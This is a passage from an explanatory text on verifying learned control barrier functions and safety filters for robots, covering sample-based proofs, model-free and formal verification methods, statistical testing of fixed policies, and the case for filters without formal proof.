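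Selecting the best of several versions weakens the evidence further. If researchers test five versions ten times each, and every version fails 20 per cent of the time, there is a 43 per cent chance that at least one version completes all ten runs without failing.

### A proof from closely spaced samples

To prove that a learned barrier function is valid, Robey and colleagues need an exact model of the dynamics, a written description of the states that obey the safety rule, and expert demonstrations inside that set. They draw a small ball around every expert state, and the balls together form the region to certify. The layer of artificial unsafe samples described earlier surrounds this region.

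The learned function h has to meet three conditions, each with a positive margin γ:

h ≥ γ_safe at the expert states that are not too close to the layer

h ≤ −γ_unsafe at the samples in the layer

∇h · (f + Bu) + αh ≥ γ_dyn at every expert state, where u is the expert's action

The third adds a margin to the fall condition. It uses the expert's action to show that an acceptable action exists. Demonstrations are therefore most useful when they show how to move away from danger, which a careful expert rarely has to do.

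The margins are needed because the conditions apply only at the samples, while the system also passes between them. Suppose that h changes by at most L per unit of distance and that every point in the layer is within a distance ε of a sample. Then h is at most −γ_unsafe + Lε anywhere in the layer, which is negative if ε is less than γ_unsafe/L. The same reasoning extends the other two conditions to the points between expert states. If all three hold, a system that starts where h ≥ 0 and always satisfies the fall condition stays there. (The controller must also respond to the state without sudden jumps.)

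Robey and colleagues checked every condition in a two-dimensional example. The unsafe margin was 0.3 and every point in the layer was within 0.033 of a sample, so h could change by up to 9 per unit of distance there. The fall condition was much stricter. Its margin was 0.01 and every point was within 0.017 of an expert state, which limited the rate of change to 0.6. The example met all these limits, but the check was slightly weaker than the theorem requires. It treated the slope at each sample as the maximum for the surrounding neighbourhood, although the slope can be a little steeper between samples.

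The certified region was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.40, although the safety rule allowed both coordinates to be as high as 1. Simulated runs that started well outside the ring also moved into it and stayed, but the proof doesn't cover those runs. The harmless centre of the ring is also outside the certified region. The researchers suggest adding such enclosed areas to the region, because the system cannot leave them without first passing through the ring.

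The main difficulty is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the region is 60 times as wide as the allowed spacing between samples, covering it takes about 3,600 samples in two dimensions and 47 billion in six. Demonstrations can reduce this number by showing which part of the state space matters, but they cannot remove the exponential growth.

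For the aircraft problem, which has six state variables, the researchers trained one neural network on automatically generated flights from 400 starting positions and another on flights by people playing a browser game. Both networks kept the aircraft apart from every starting position tested, but the researchers checked the full set of conditions only for the two-dimensional example. Neural networks also make the conditions harder to check, because computing the exact limit on a network's rate of change is intractable in general and simple upper bounds are often far too high. The third condition also needs a limit on how fast the slope itself changes, and in 2020 the researchers knew of no general method for finding one except sampling.

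This proof uses no failed demonstrations. The written safety rule and the artificial layer specify everything h must exclude. Failures could still help people discover that the written rule is incomplete.

### Replacing the exact model

Exact models of real robots are rarely available. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to approximate models of the dynamics and sensors, provided the errors have a known limit. They also tested it in the CARLA driving simulator with a controller that used camera images.

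A less accurate model requires larger margins. If the model's prediction of how fast the state changes could be wrong by up to 0.2 units per second, and h changes by up to 3 per unit, then the predicted rate of change of h could be wrong by up to 0.6 per second, and the fall condition would need at least that much margin. Someone also has to establish the error limit, which is difficult for a camera in fog or a tyre on ice.

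*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no model. Its data are single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with the sampled states at the corners. It then assigns a value of the barrier function to each corner and interpolates linearly between them.

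The next state from a point inside a triangle is unknown, but it differs from the weighted average of the corners' next states by at most Lc, where c is the longest side of the triangle. L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The algorithm requires the barrier condition to hold at every corner with a margin for this error, which is enough to prove that the condition holds throughout the triangle.

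In one two-dimensional example, L was 4.05 and the sampled states were 0.02 apart. If each grid square is cut diagonally, c is 0.028, so the next state could be off by 0.11 in a region 2 units wide. Covering the region took 10,201 recorded steps, and the same grid in six dimensions would need about a trillion. Strong and colleagues can reduce the number of steps by adding samples only where needed, but they tested this method only in two dimensions.

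The method also requires a valid upper bound on L. The researchers point to ways of estimating it from data, but if the estimate is too low, the proof no longer holds. Collecting the samples can also be unsafe. In this example, one step from the state (−1, 1) leads to (−1.2, −0.1), which is outside the permitted region. That step is harmless in a simulator, but a robot would have to fail to record it.

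### Checking the function after training

In formal verification, researchers can train a barrier function any way they like, then use an algorithm to prove that it is valid or find a state where it is not.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, do this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the state space into pieces, and on each piece h is a linear function, w · x + b. A system can leave the safe region only where h = 0. The algorithm therefore has to check only the pieces that the boundary passes through, and on each of them the condition is

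w · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes. Suppose w = (2, −1) on some piece, and the state at one boundary point is changing at a rate of (1, 3). Then w · f = 2 − 3 = −1, so the system is leaving the safe region and the barrier function is invalid.

To find the boundary, the algorithm picks a point where h is positive and another where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the distance between them. It then moves from piece to neighbouring piece until it has covered the whole boundary. It also checks that all starting states are inside the region and all forbidden states are outside.

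Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems with two to six state variables. They proved that 17 were valid and seven were not, so training alone does not guarantee that a network is valid. An earlier method could verify only five of the 24 and could not prove that any were invalid.

The time needed to check a network rises steeply with the number of state variables. Checking a 20-unit network for a six-dimensional system took about 5,100 times as long as checking a 32-unit network for a two-dimensional system. The method also treats the policy as part of the dynamics, so a new policy needs a new proof.

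In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) allow the controller to choose among actions, as a safety filter does. Their algorithm divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in other dimensions, and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the barrier condition in each piece. If the lower bound is at least zero at every corner, the condition holds throughout that piece. If the upper bound shows a violation, the function is invalid. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the algorithm cuts the piece in two across its longest edge and tries again.

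Vertovec and colleagues verified all six networks they tested, the largest with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. Two networks took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for a standard solver, which ran out of time on two others. The slowest verification took 36 minutes and involved checking about 3 million pieces. Moderately large networks therefore no longer seem to be the main obstacle, but none of the examples had more than a few state variables.

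Both methods start from known dynamics and a written description of the safe or forbidden states. In many of the cases above, people used labels because they could not write such a description. For the barrier function with slack variables, verification could prove that a wheelchair can stay inside the learned region, but not that the region excludes every door frame, because only the labels show where the door frames are. Similarly, a verified filter for the bag of sweets would be guaranteed to avoid only what its classifier classifies as a spill, and only if its world model predicts correctly.

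### Testing a fixed policy

A statistical guarantee doesn't need a model of the dynamics or a formula for failure, as long as someone can recognise a failure when it happens. It also covers the whole system, including sensor errors that a proof might exclude by assumption. The clean-record formula above gives the bound if the policy stays the same, the runs are independent, and the test conditions match those of actual use.

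Establishing a low failure rate takes a lot of testing time. If a run takes two minutes, 300 runs without a failure take 10 hours and establish a rate below 1 per cent. Establishing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous testing. For a rate below one in a million, a single robot would need more than 11 years. If one run fails, establishing the 1 per cent limit takes about 470 runs instead of 300.

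Retraining the policy, changing the filter's threshold, or moving the robot to a different kind of building means counting runs from zero again. Simulation makes large numbers of runs practical, but the bound then applies to the simulated robot. The bound also covers how often failures occur, not how serious they are.

### The case for fewer failures without a proof

A learned filter can still be worth using despite these limits. SECURE and the latent safety filter both made real robots fail much less often in tests. For many tasks the realistic alternative is the same robot without a filter, because nobody can write down the failure set or collect enough samples for a proof.

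A safety proof can also fail in practice when its assumptions are false. A wheelchair whose barrier function was verified with a model that assumes a dry floor may slide into a wall on a wet one. A filter trained on real collisions might have learned from one that happened on a wet floor. Insisting on proof could lead people to choose the system with the simpler model over the one that fails less often.

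A filter can prevent most failures but only a small share of the harm. Suppose a robot bumps into furniture 100 times a year, causing 1 unit of damage each time, and falls down the stairs once, causing 500 units. A filter that prevents 80 of the bumps cuts failures by 79 per cent but damage by only 13 per cent. Common failures are the easiest to learn from, so a filter may well prevent these and miss the rare, serious ones.

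People may also use a robot differently once it has a filter. If the filter reduces failures per hour by 60 per cent but the owner then runs the robot near people for three times as many hours, total failures rise by 20 per cent. The argument for an unproved filter is therefore strongest when the filter is added to existing protection, such as a low speed limit and an emergency stop, and much weaker when someone wants to remove a fence because the filter did well in ten tests.
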